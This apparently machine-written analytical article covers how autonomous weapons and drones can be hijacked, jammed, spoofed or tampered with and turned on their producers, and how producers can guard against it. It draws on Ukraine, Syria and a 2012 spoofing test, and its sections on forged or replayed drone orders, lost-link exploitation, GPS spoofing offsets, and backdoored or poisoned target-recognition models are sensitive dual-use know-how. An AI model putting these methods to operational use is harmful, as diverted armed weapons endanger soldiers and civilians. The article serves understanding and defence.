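# Autonomous weapons turned against the states that made them: how tampering works and how producers can guard against it

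## What it means to turn an autonomous weapon against its producer

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Its software selects targets using information from its sensors, its stored data and its orders, so an enemy who can alter any of these may be able to change what the weapon strikes. For the state that made the weapon (the producer), the worst case is a strike on its own soldiers, civilians or allies. Sometimes another state (the user) has bought the weapon and operates it, and the user's people are usually nearest to the weapon when something goes wrong.

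Armies have always faced the risk that an enemy will capture their guns and use them. An enemy could turn an autonomous weapon against the soldiers who launched it without ever having physical access to it, and those soldiers might not learn of the interference until the weapon returns to attack them.

### Autonomous, remotely piloted and loitering weapons

The most widely used definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which describes a system that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the Pentagon had dropped the word "human", which appeared before "operator" in the 2012 version, but still defined an operator as a person. A United Nations group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, has been drafting its own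 definition. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target". The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) finds the group's most recent draft workable and urges states not to narrow it. The term is used much more loosely outside these documents. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues that it has no settled meaning, and the White House has ordered a review of the directive.

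With a remotely piloted drone, by contrast, a person on the ground flies the aircraft and decides when it fires, over a radio or satellite connection called the command link. A semi-autonomous weapon, as the directive uses the term, falls between the two. It engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A weapon released to find and hit any tank of a certain model is therefore autonomous, even though a person chose the model. This distinction matters for the risk of a weapon turning on its own side, because a description of a class of objects may fit the producer's equipment as well as the enemy's. By the time the weapon meets an actual tank, the person who would have known the difference is no longer involved in the decision.

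A loitering munition is a drone that waits over an area and then dives on a target. Either a person or the weapon itself may choose the target, and Just Security gives examples of both kinds. The Israeli Harpy, which could find and destroy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s, arguably meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 did not, since a person piloted them until the final dive. A 2021 United Nations report described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters with no data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this. The Altius, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission alone, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still had to approve each strike. In a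 case like the Altius, human control depends on settings and procedure as much as on engineering, and an intruder might change the settings.

### The drone at Zaporizhzhia

For years, the large-scale use of machine vision in the war between Russia and Ukraine was limited to the last stage of an attack, when a drone locked on to a target that an operator had chosen. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya-type drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Ukraine regards these as the first civilian deaths from a drone of this kind.

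The details come from a New York Times investigation, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises. Ukrainian investigators found cameras in the wreckage but no antenna for communicating with an operator. The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. It carried small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The investigators believe that an operator programs such a drone to fly towards a chosen place, such as a petrol station, and that the drone then picks a target, such as a propane tank, from the classes of object its makers trained it to recognise. According to Yildirim (2026), in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, this drone was heading for the propane tanks when it hit a wall and blew up.

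The technical findings come from one side in the war, Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident, and the wreckage that the reporters photographed came from two other drones. How much the machine decided is arguable, because a person seems to have picked the petrol station. By the American test the case still leans towards autonomy, because "propane tanks" is a class and nobody selected these particular ones. Ukraine has tested systems that choose their own targets in Crimea. In September, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reported that a Swedish drone had also chosen its own target, while relying on a map that a human had drawn.

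### The parts an enemy could reach

The most obvious way to attack an autonomous weapon is through its command link, which carries orders to the weapon and data back from it. An enemy can try to jam the link with noise or send false orders that appear to come from the operator. If the investigators are right, the Zaporizhzhia drones could not be attacked this way.

Every weapon that travels to a target also needs a way to determine its own position. Many drones calculate theirs from satellite signals such as GPS, and an enemy can broadcast fake signals that the receiver accepts as genuine. Engineers call this spoofing. The drones at Zaporizhzhia carried stored images of the terrain, which they could have used to stay on course. Satellite spoofing doesn't affect a drone that steers only by such images, but an enemy then has a reason to tamper with the images.

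Target recognition is what most distinguishes these weapons from older guided ones. A trained model classifies what it finds in data from cameras or other sensors. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Vignard gives the example of someone altering a stop sign so that a self-driving car's network reads it as a speed limit and the car acts on the mistake. The change can be so small that a person sees nothing odd. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. A weapon making the equivalent mistake would classify a harmless or friendly object as a target.

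An enemy may also tamper with a weapon long before launch. Much of the relevant technology comes from civilian companies, and Vignard points out that militaries often add security to such components afterwards, when it should have been part of the design. A supplier's employee could plant a backdoor, a hidden function to be triggered later, or someone could corrupt the data used to train the recognition model. Vignard also cites a 2014 review of established weapons by Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's head of operational testing, which found significant cyber vulnerabilities in nearly all the American systems it covered. That finding does not establish that an intruder could have aimed the weapons.

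Finally, an opponent can learn from the machine itself once it has crashed or failed to explode. Several of the drones sent against Zaporizhzhia came down largely intact. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, also reports that the computer was not encrypted, so the Ukrainian experts could read which kinds of object the software looked for. Knowing what a weapon counts as a target helps a defender hide from the next drone, and it would also help an attacker who wants to feed the weapon a false target.

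### Denial, diversion and redirection

Interference with a weapon can achieve very different things, and public discussion of "hacked drones" tends to run them together.

Denial stops a weapon from working or from reaching its target, as when jamming cuts the command link to a remotely piloted drone and it drops into a field. Diversion sends the weapon off course, to a place the attacker did not choose precisely. For example, a drone given a false satellite position comes down wherever the error and its remaining fuel take it. Redirection makes the weapon strike something the attacker chose, in this case the producer's own people or property.

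A diverted drone that lands on an apartment block in the producer's capital can kill as many people as a redirected one. But an attacker who can redirect a weapon can do it again, against a more valuable target, while one who can only divert it relies on luck for where it lands. Because either kind of attack can send a weapon across a border, wreckage on the wrong side is weak evidence of redirection. The American directive's terms do little to distinguish the two. It lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and cyber-attacks together as causes of "failure", and its term for striking the wrong thing, "unintended engagement", covers both accidents and enemy action.

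Redirection also takes a good deal more than denial. Four conditions have to hold at the same moment:

1. The weapon has a live warhead. A hijacked reconnaissance drone may spy for the wrong side or crash into something, but it is not much of a weapon. The same goes for a munition that has not yet armed itself.
2. Something of the producer's lies within range. The user's own troops nearly always do, since they launched the weapon. The producer's cities often do not, particularly when the producer has exported the weapon to a distant war. Time counts as well as distance. Vignard notes that the longer a weapon stays out, above all without contact, the longer an enemy has to find a flaw and use it, and loitering munitions stay out by design.
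3. The weapon accepts a false order or a false picture. A false order names a new target and passes for a genuine command. A false picture leaves the orders alone and changes what the weapon takes to be the case, for example where it is or whose vehicle it has in view. Codes that prove who sent a command protect against the false order and do little about the false picture.
4. No one stops it in time. A supervising operator can break off an attack only if the link works and the operator sees that something is wrong. Vignard adds a less obvious difficulty. Trained systems sometimes find odd but good solutions, as when the Go program AlphaGo played a move in 2016 that experts called non-human. Operators who have grown used to such surprises lose one of the signs by which they could have recognised sabotage.

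The producer can stop the attack by blocking any one of the four steps, which favours the defence, at least for a single weapon. Demonstrating one step, such as breaking into a drone's software, is also far from showing that someone could turn an armed drone against its producer.

### Early warnings, and some elephants

Peter W. Singer, a strategist at the New America Foundation, described redirection at the first Future of War Conference in 2015. Vice's *When the Killer Robots Arrive, They'll Get Hacked* reports that he began with the Department of Homeland Security and a group of college students, who had each managed to change a drone's GPS location. The most extreme form he described was "ultimate co-option", with the example of "recoding all American systems as Chinese systems". A soldier would question such an instruction, but a computer would carry it out if the intruder had the necessary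 access. The attack depends mostly on that access, and Singer offered the recoding as a possibility without citing a case.

Missy Cummings, a specialist in automation who spoke at the same event, thought autonomous weapons were a long way off. Cummings said that artificial intelligence was still in its infancy and that drones had to leave the decision to an operator. That was a fair description of 2015, but after Zaporizhzhia it is no longer a reason to put the question aside.

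Vignard's UNIDIR paper, which grew partly out of an expert meeting in November 2015, gives diplomats a scenario in which an enemy subverts an autonomous weapon so that it attacks critical infrastructure, civilians, the forces that deployed it, or their allies. Besides the destruction, Vignard expected trust in autonomous systems to collapse and perhaps a whole class of weapons to be grounded. The paper does not trace a complete route from intrusion to strike or estimate how likely such an attack is. The chair of the United Nations talks had asked that year whether anyone could make autonomous machines foolproof against hacking, and Vignard wrote that industry experts appeared to say clearly that no one could.

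*War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) describes a much older precedent. It treats the war elephant as an early autonomous weapon that was strong, trained, able to act with few commands, and dependent on a handler, the mahout, who knew the animal well. In 1023 the Ghaznavid ruler Mahmud was campaigning in India against the Raja of Kalanger. The Raja's saboteurs put intoxicating drugs in the water of Mahmud's elephants, which then rampaged through his camp. Mahmud ordered them killed, but the mahouts regained enough control to lead them into the forest, where they recovered. The paper compares this with an enemy making an Iranian Shahed drone or an American Switchblade strike its own operators.

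The comparison is fairly close. The saboteurs worked through the supplies, much as a modern attacker might work through a software supplier, and did not interfere with the commands that passed between mahout and elephant. The animals were also already dangerous and already inside the camp. But the Raja's men could count only on havoc somewhere among the tents and could not direct the elephants at a particular one, so the episode is closer to diversion than to redirection.

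The same paper describes two other battles. At Megara in 266 BC, the besieged townspeople set pigs alight and drove them at the enemy's elephants. The elephants fled and the siege collapsed, which makes this a case of denial. In 331 BC, according to the paper, Alexander's troops crowded Darius's elephants into a narrow space where they lost their mahouts, and the animals then did more harm to their own side than to Alexander's.

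### The command link as weakness and safeguard

In 1023 the handlers saved both the camp and the elephants because they could still reach the animals after the poison had taken effect. The modern counterpart of the mahout's voice is the command link, which an enemy can jam or hijack. Producers can remove that risk by building a weapon without a link, but then they have no way to call it back.

Jamming pushes armies towards the second option. Feldman and colleagues describe how Ukraine, facing heavy Russian jamming, fielded drones that could operate without human supervision, and Vignard records the argument that jamming makes autonomy necessary for a resilient arsenal. The Zaporizhzhia drones, with no antenna at all, would take that reasoning to its limit. Neither an enemy nor the people who launched it can communicate with such a drone, so if its operators discover a minute after take-off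 that someone has altered its list of targets, they cannot intervene. Vignard asks whether operators who learn of a flaw in a weapon that stays out for long periods with little contact can repair it remotely, recall it or at least shut it down.

An attacker can try to send orders in flight to a drone that has a radio link. If the link is removed, the attacker can still corrupt the drone's software, maps or training data before launch, or deceive its sensors on the way. Tampering before launch is probably harder to arrange, because it requires access to a factory, a supplier or a depot. If it succeeds, though, the last of the four conditions for redirection is already met, because nobody is in a position to intervene.

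## Taking over the radio link

Most armed drones still have a command link, including many that can carry out part of an attack on their own. The operator uses the link to tell the drone where to fly, when to arm the warhead, what to attack and when to return. The drone sends back video, its position and its battery or fuel level. The radios at each end also exchange messages that the operator never sees, such as requests to reconnect after the signal drops.

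An enemy can abuse this traffic by listening in, by recording a genuine order and sending it again, or by composing a false one. Listening in shows the enemy the drone's camera feed, and often what the operator means to attack, but the owner keeps control of the drone. An enemy can replay an order without understanding the recording, as long as they noticed what the drone did when it first received the order. But a replay can only repeat an order the operator has already given. Composing a false order is the most direct way to redirect the drone, because the order can name a target that no operator chose.

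### Listening in

In the best-known case, Iranian-backed militants in Iraq regularly captured live video from American Predator drones (Gorman, Dreazen and Cole, 2009, *Insurgents hack U.S. drones*, Wall Street Journal). The video was unencrypted, so they could intercept it with programs such as SkyGrabber, sold online for $25.95. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*, the U.S. military discovered the problem in December 2008, when it captured a militant whose laptop contained recorded feeds. The Daily Beast (2009) reported that the government had known about the weakness since the 1990s but had assumed that local adversaries would not know how to exploit it.

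Officials said they had no evidence that the militants ever controlled a drone, and software that only receives a signal could not have given them control. The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'* (2009) quoted a commentator who found it mind-boggling that television sets had copy protection on their cables while the drones' video had none.

Cheap drones brought the same weakness back. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army Research Centre based on 38 interviews, describes the first-person-view (FPV) drones that pilots in Ukraine fly using video goggles. The early ones sent analogue video, and a soldier who tuned a portable receiver to the right frequency could watch the picture and work out what the drone was about to hit. Newer digital links hop between frequencies in a pattern shared by the drone's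 radio and the pilot's, which makes interception much harder.

### False orders in Ukraine and Syria

*Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes a unit of Ukraine's 112th Territorial Defense Brigade that has sent false orders to Russian drones. The officer in charge, call sign "Secret", says his soldiers pretend to be the original operator. For a time they exploited a command that tells a drone to reconnect. The drone would disconnect from its operator, fail to reconnect and fall to the ground.

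The same unit can hold some drones in place without sending any orders. These drones respond to jamming by turning back towards the last place where they had a stable signal. The soldiers can switch the jammer on to turn a drone back and off to let it come forward again, repeating this until it runs out of fuel.

Both techniques deny the operator the use of the drone. The reconnect command did make the drones obey someone else, but it only made them crash. To aim a drone at something, the soldiers would have needed working steering commands and probably the video. Laichter and Moroziuk write that the unit exploited the command "for a time", which suggests the method has stopped working. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst at the Royal United Services Institute, told the reporters that any advantage in this contest is temporary.

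Other units have landed enemy drones intact. Ukrinform's *SOF unit seizes Russian recon drone in Chernihiv region* quotes Ukrainian special forces as saying they took control of a Russian Takhion reconnaissance drone and landed it in good condition on Ukrainian-held territory. The Insider's *The AFU intercept quadcopter launched by the Russian military* describes footage of a similar episode, in which Alexander Sladkov, a Russian state-media correspondent, watches a Mavic consumer quadcopter fly away from the Russians who launched it. Neither report mentions a weapon on board.

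The drones that attacked Russian bases in Syria in January 2018 carried explosives. According to the Russian defence ministry's account, reported in DFRLab's *#PutinAtWar*, 13 improvised drones approached the Khmeimim air base and the naval facility at Tartus, anti-aircraft systems destroyed seven, and electronic warfare units intercepted the other six. The ministry said in a briefing, which appears in RNT Foundation's *Russia “Missiles & EW Defeated Drone Swarm Attack”* (2018), that these six "landed at assigned coordinates". If so, Russian forces chose where armed enemy drones came down, which is a large part of what redirection requires. But the claim depends on the ministry's own account, and "electronic warfare" can mean false satellite signals as well as false orders. The New Arab (2018) also quotes the ministry as saying that three of the six exploded on hitting the ground, which sounds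 more like a crash than a controlled landing.

No verified case has become public in which an enemy took over an armed drone by radio and flew it back at the people who launched it. The closest is a claim by Ukraine's 210th Assault Regiment, which Censor.NET's *Fighters of 210th Assault Regiment hacked enemy reconnaissance UAV* reports from a social media video. The regiment says it hacked a Russian reconnaissance drone and used the intercepted signal to guide one of its own FPV drones onto a Russian position. The Russian drone therefore helped in an attack on its own side but didn't strike anything itself. The soldiers say they intercepted a signal instead of sending up a drone to scout, which would fit a captured video feed as well as a captured aircraft.

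The lack of cases is some evidence that such attacks are difficult. Soldiers on both sides in Ukraine constantly publish videos of their successes, so if they regularly sent drones back, it would probably be known. A single secret operation might have gone unnoticed, particularly if the victims took it for a malfunction. Defenders also have less reason to send a drone back than to bring it down, because crashing it already ends the threat, and flying it back would take more time, more knowledge of its commands and enough fuel for the return trip.

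### Proving who sent an order

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. It would have kept the militants in Iraq from watching the Predators' video, but by itself it does not stop false orders. An enemy who cannot read an encrypted order can still record it and send it again later. With some ciphers, the enemy can also alter a message without being able to read it, so that the drone decrypts something different from what the operator sent.

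Engineers therefore add an authentication tag. The operator's radio and the drone hold the same secret key. The radio runs the order and the key through a mathematical function to produce a short number, the tag, which it sends with the order. The drone repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and carries out the order only if the two tags match. If an enemy changes even one bit of the order, the old tag no longer matches, and nobody can work out the new one without the key.

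A replayed order arrives with a valid tag, so the radio also numbers each order and includes the number when calculating the tag. If the last order the drone accepted was number 412, it ignores anything numbered 412 or lower, and an enemy can't relabel an old recording as 413 because the tag would be wrong. The drone can miss some orders and still accept later ones, since the numbers only have to rise. It has to keep its count through a loss of power, because if it restarts from zero with the same key, every old recording becomes valid again. A counter alone doesn't catch an order that the enemy intercepts before it reaches the drone and delivers an hour later, so a careful designer also gives each order an expiry time.

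Without the key, an enemy can only guess. A tag of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so an enemy who makes *r* guesses a second needs 2ⁿ/*r* seconds to try them all, and half that on average. At 1,000 guesses a second the times are as follows:

| Tag length | Possible tags | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 65,536 | about 66 seconds |
| 32 bits | about 4.3 billion | about 50 days |
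| 64 bits | about 18 billion billion | about 585 million years |

An enemy who guessed 1,000 times a second throughout a ten-hour flight would make 36 million attempts, with a slightly under 1 per cent chance of finding a 32-bit tag. If the enemy did this to a fleet of thousands, some guesses would succeed. With a 64-bit tag, the chance for each drone falls to about one in 500 billion, and the tag takes up only eight bytes of each order. A designer could instead make the drone stop accepting orders after, say, ten wrong tags, but then anyone could cut off the operator by sending ten wrong tags.

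The key has to be much longer than the tag. An enemy has to send each guess at a tag to the drone itself, which limits how fast they can try them. But an enemy who has recorded one order with its tag can test possible keys on other computers, without that limit. At a trillion keys a second, trying every 64-bit key would take about seven months, and trying every 128-bit key would take about ten billion billion years. Keys this long are already common. *In the world's most jammed battlefield, a Kyiv company keeps the signal*, from Euromaidan Press, describes handheld radios made by the Ukrainian company Himera that use standard 256-bit encryption.

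### Why links still fail

Despite this favourable mathematics, attackers can still send some drones false orders, partly because drones are so numerous and inexpensive. Ukrainian companies produced 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, according to Molloy, and the armed forces used more than 200,000 a month. Many of the parts, and some whole aircraft, come from the civilian market. Somebody has to load a secret key into every drone and its controller, even though the drone may fly only once, and a unit in a hurry will be tempted to use one key for all its drones or no key at all.

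Good long-range links are also expensive. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist known as "Flash" who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, has called for an encrypted link that resists jamming, works at 300 to 400 kilometres and carries high-definition video with little delay. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine needs to build its own high-speed Mesh tech* reports that Western modems cost too much, while the Chinese supply Russia.

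An enemy can also extract a key from a captured drone and send orders that pass every check, because a tag proves only that the sender has the key. Enemies can also bypass the cryptography by attacking the computers used to run the drones. In February 2024 Ukraine's military intelligence agency announced that it had hacked a Russian system for drone control. Hromadske Radio's *DIU hacked Russian software for UAV control* (2024) reports that Russian operators used the software to fly drones from a computer, to load new firmware (the software that runs a drone's basic functions) and to maintain the system that distinguishes friend from foe. The servers stopped working and the software locked its users out. This attack, too, only denied operators the use of their system, but someone who can reach a system with those functions may be able to do worse than switch it off.

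Cryptography cannot stop an enemy from exploiting a drone's default behaviour. A designer has to decide whether a drone that loses its signal will carry on, land, circle or turn back. An enemy who knows the rule can trigger it by jamming, as the 112th Brigade did, without sending a false order that the drone could reject. Turning back is dangerous for an armed drone, even if it seems cautious, because it sends a live warhead towards its own side. The Ukrainian unit used the rule only to waste fuel. The reconnect trick exploited a simpler mistake, since the drones apparently did not check who had sent that command, and housekeeping messages need authentication tags as much as attack orders do.

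### Relay networks between Russian drones

Some forces depend on links that belong to others. Russian operators controlled some of their long-range attack drones through smuggled and stolen terminals for Starlink, the American company SpaceX's satellite internet service, until SpaceX blocked the unauthorised terminals in February 2026. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*, the loss pushed Russian developers to speed up work on networks in which drones relay signals to one another.

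Engineers call this arrangement a mesh network. Each radio can connect to several others and pass on their messages, and the route changes as radios move or disappear. Moroziuk (2026) explains in *'Very difficult to defeat'* that the Russian chains begin at relay stations on the ground, near the front line or along the Russian and Belarusian borders, and continue from drone to drone into Ukraine. Michael Bohnert, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, compares a simple chain to a line of people passing buckets to a fire, and a mesh to three or four such lines side by side, where people can also pass buckets from one line to another.

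On 29 September 2026 Russian forces released footage of a strike on the Inkom business centre in Kyiv, a city with many jammers. According to Beskrestnov, a distant operator used live video to steer a jet-powered Geran-5 into the building. A second drone circled nearly three kilometres above, relaying the signal to the first and filming the attack.

The range of these networks has roughly doubled in a year. Militarnyi's *KI Insights* (2026) puts it at 150 to 175 kilometres from the farthest ground station. Ukrainska Pravda's *Shahed-type drones fly deeper into Ukrainian rear using relay drones* (2026) reports that Beskrestnov said in April the range could reach 220 kilometres, but only if the drone flies very high. The video also arrives with a delay, but this matters little for fixed targets such as fuel depots or railway stations.

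A mesh is hard to jam because its remaining radios can route around a lost one. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drones build self-healing relay chains using Chinese tech* (2025) reported that operators could keep control even with 80 per cent of the drones shot down. Jamming can still work, at least over one city. Safronov's *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications* (2026) describes how Ukraine installed jamming equipment at hundreds of sites across Kyiv in a few weeks. Beskrestnov, who announced the operation, said that it forced the Russians to pause, modify their drones and look for other solutions. A month earlier, he had raised the possibility of relays hidden inside the city, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Hidden repeaters may enable online Shahed guidance over Kyiv* (2026).

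Ukraine jammed the network over Kyiv. How hard it would be to take over the network instead depends on what the drones check. In a mesh, every drone has to accept messages relayed by other machines. If each drone checks only that its neighbour holds the network's shared key, an enemy who obtains that key from one drone can give orders to all of them. It is safer for the operator's station to add a tag to each order, made for the receiving drone with a key that the relays do not have. A relay under enemy control could then lose or delay an order but could not change it.

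### Flying without a link

The alternative is to do without radio control for some or all of the flight. One way to do this and keep the human pilot is to send the signal through a fibre-optic cable. Since March 2024 both sides have flown FPV drones that trail a cable as thin as a hair, and jammers cannot affect the signal inside it. Molloy gives a typical range of 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, with later reports of 40 to 50. However, the spool is heavy, the cable catches on trees, and the range is too short for a weapon that has to cross hundreds of kilometres.

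Other drones need the pilot only until the last stretch. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a Ukrainian drone whose link drops out several times on the way to its target. Once the pilot has confirmed the target, the drone can guide itself the rest of the way, which protected this attack from jamming. The drone's video was still exposed, and the footage became public because Russian forces reportedly intercepted it.

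A drone that never uses a link, like the ones at Zaporizhzhia, is safe from false orders in flight, but its owners can't call it back or see video of what it is about to hit. Russia seems to have found these drawbacks unacceptable for at least one weapon, the V2U strike drone. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025* (2025) cited Ukrainian military intelligence as saying that the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* reports that the Russians have fitted it with a mesh modem of the kind their other drones use.

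An autonomous weapon with a radio link is in one respect easier to hijack than a remotely piloted drone. Someone who steals a piloted drone has to fly it all the way to the new target, which takes a steady connection and usually the video feed. With an autonomous weapon, the hijacker might need to send only one false order, naming a new area or class of target, and the weapon could then carry out the attack itself. The hijacker would then have reason to jam the link, so that the owners couldn't correct the order or shut the weapon down. Because a single accepted message can matter as much as control of the whole flight, orders that change the weapon's targets need the strictest checks of all.

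## Feeding a weapon false satellite positions

A drone that rejects every forged order can still attack the wrong place if it miscalculates its position. Most long-range drones find their position using signals from navigation satellites, such as America's GPS, Russia's GLONASS, China's BeiDou and Europe's Galileo. An enemy who imitates those signals can send a drone off course without giving it any orders, because the drone continues to follow its operator's genuine instructions using a false position.

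### How a receiver finds its position

*UAVs Path Deviation Attacks* (2021) explains that the satellites have synchronised clocks and that each one broadcasts the time and data about its orbit. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a receiver can calculate its distance from a satellite from how long the signal took to arrive. If the receiver's clock were perfect, distances to three satellites would be enough to find its position. Cheap clocks are imperfect, so the receiver uses a fourth satellite to work out its clock's error as well.

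The satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals are very weak by the time they arrive. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) says this makes them easy to interfere with. Jamming leaves the receiver with no position to report, and the drone can switch to another method of navigation. A spoofed receiver reports the wrong position, speed or time but seems to work normally, so the drone has no obvious reason to switch.

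In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) judged a sophisticated spoofer to be orders of magnitude harder to develop than a jammer. They estimated that more than 100 university researchers around the world could build such a spoofer from scratch with a year of dedicated work.

### Where a misled weapon ends up

A little algebra shows what spoofing can do. Let *x* be the weapon's true position and *b* the error that the spoofer adds, so that the receiver reports *x* + *b*. (Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, use the same model with a small term for random noise.) The autopilot steers until the reported position matches the programmed destination, or waypoint, *w*. At that moment *x* + *b* = *w*, so the weapon's true position is

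*x* = *w* − *b*

The minus sign means that the weapon misses in the opposite direction to the error. Suppose a spoofer shifts a drone's reported position 30 kilometres west. When the drone is over its target, its receiver places it 30 kilometres west of the target, so the autopilot keeps flying east. The drone dives 30 kilometres east of the target.

Where the drone ends up depends only on the error at the moment of arrival. If the drone leaves the spoofer's range early and picks up the true signals again, *b* returns to zero and the drone can get back on course if it has enough fuel.

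To make the weapon hit a chosen place *p*, the attacker has to create an error of exactly *w* − *p*, which requires knowing the weapon's programmed destination, *w*. The owner sets *w* before launch and has no reason to broadcast it. An attacker can guess it from the drone's heading or from what the enemy usually attacks, but the weapon will miss *p* by as much as the guess is wrong. If the guess is 5 kilometres out, the weapon lands 5 kilometres from *p*, and a drone's warhead does most of its damage within tens of metres. Spoofing diverts a weapon from its target much more easily than it redirects it to a chosen one, because any large error is enough to divert it and the attacker doesn't have to guess *w*.

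Eldosouky, Ferdowsi and Saad (2019), in *Drones in Distress*, reach the same result by geometry. They model a thief who spoofs delivery drones to capture them. The drone plots a straight line from its false position to its real destination, and its actual path runs parallel to that line. The thief has to keep choosing false positions that make the parallel path lead to where they are waiting, so they need to know the drone's destination and its true position at every step. A thief who wants to stay undetected can shift the reported position only a limited distance each time. Sometimes no shift within that limit gives the right path, and the thief can only send the drone in roughly the right direction.

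Autonomous weapons weaken this protection. A drone that dives on fixed coordinates helps the attacker only if it arrives within metres of the spot the attacker chose. But if a weapon searches an area several kilometres wide for any vehicle of a certain type, the attacker might only need to move the search area over the producer's own troops, so an error of a few kilometres in guessing *w* might not matter.

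### The helicopter at White Sands

Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin tested spoofing on a real aircraft on 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. They set up their spoofer on a hilltop at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, about 620 metres from a Hornet Mini, an unmanned helicopter about 1.5 metres long. The university owned the helicopter, and the team had not modified it. Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace* gives its price as $80,000. The helicopter carried a civil GPS receiver, an altimeter, a magnetometer and inertial sensors, which track motion without outside signals. Its software combined their readings into one estimate of its position.

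The helicopter hovered automatically about 18 metres up. The spoofer then sent signals that closely matched the genuine ones but were stronger, and the receiver immediately began to follow them. When the team made the reported position drift in one direction, the autopilot compensated by flying the opposite way, as the formula predicts. In the last three demonstrations they made the helicopter appear to be rising, and it dropped sharply.

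That drop happened even though the helicopter had some protection against it. Its software took height from the altimeter and ignored the GPS height. But it still used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the helicopter's next height, and this was enough for the team to force the helicopter down. A second sensor protects a drone only if the designers have checked every way satellite data enters the calculation.

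UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* called the test on a drone helicopter the first known unequivocal demonstration that taking over a drone by GPS spoofing was technically feasible. The researchers controlled the helicopter only briefly, and a safety pilot stood by to stop it from drifting away. An autopilot holds an aircraft steady by constantly correcting its position, and false positions break that process. The attacker then has to make the corrections, which requires knowing the aircraft's true position to within metres, in real time, and having a good model of how its autopilot reacts. Shepard and colleagues concluded that making a drone crash is not difficult but controlling it precisely is.

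*Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) sets out the theory of taking over a drone with false GPS signals. It defines a drone as captured once the spoofer can eventually dictate the drone's own estimates of its position and speed. The researchers used analysis and simulation to explore what the spoofer can then make the aircraft do. In the field, they captured a small helicopter and achieved "rudimentary control" of it, but it built up navigation errors it couldn't recover from and crashed.

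The conditions at White Sands favoured the attackers. The helicopter was hovering at a known spot nearby, it used unprotected civil signals, and the team knew *w* because they had ordered the hover themselves. An enemy attacking an armed drone in flight would lack these advantages, except perhaps the civil signals. But pushing a drone 30 kilometres off course doesn't require control to the metre. The experiment therefore gives more reason to worry that an enemy could divert a drone than that it could steer one to a chosen target.

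### Shaheds that flew to Belarus

Ukraine has used spoofing on a far larger scale against the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia builds as the Geran. Valerii Zaluzhny, Ukraine's former top general, described a nationwide system called Pokrova in an essay quoted by Kyiv Post. The system can replace satellite signals with false ones and suppresses satellite navigation along the whole front line and in most of Ukraine. In November 2024 Le Monde reported that Ukraine was sending Shaheds back into Russia and Belarus by altering their satellite coordinates. Litnarovych's *Ukraine Sends Shahed Drones Back to Russia and Belarus Using Spoofing Technology* relays the report, which cited a source close to Ukrainian military intelligence.

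The Institute for the Study of War reached a similar conclusion. In its view, as UNITED24 Media reported, Ukrainian forces could either land Shaheds or make them stray into Russian or Belarusian airspace. Its evidence came largely from the number of drones that the Ukrainian Air Force listed as "lost", meaning that they did not reach their targets although nobody had shot them down:

| Date of attack (2024) | Drones launched | "Lost" | Share |
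|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October | 105 | 23 | 22% |
| 26 November | 188 | 95 | 51% |
| 2 December | about 110 | 50 | 45% |

The October figures come from Euromaidan Press' *ISW* (2024), the November figures from Novyny.LIVE's *Media find out why Russian UAVs end up in Belarus*, and the December share from Euronews (2024). Novyny.LIVE adds that only five of the 95 lost drones flew towards Belarus. Most of the others probably came down in Ukraine. The "lost" category also includes decoys and drones that broke down, although breakdowns should be few if the normal failure rate is about 4 per cent, the figure Kyiv Post drew from Russian data.

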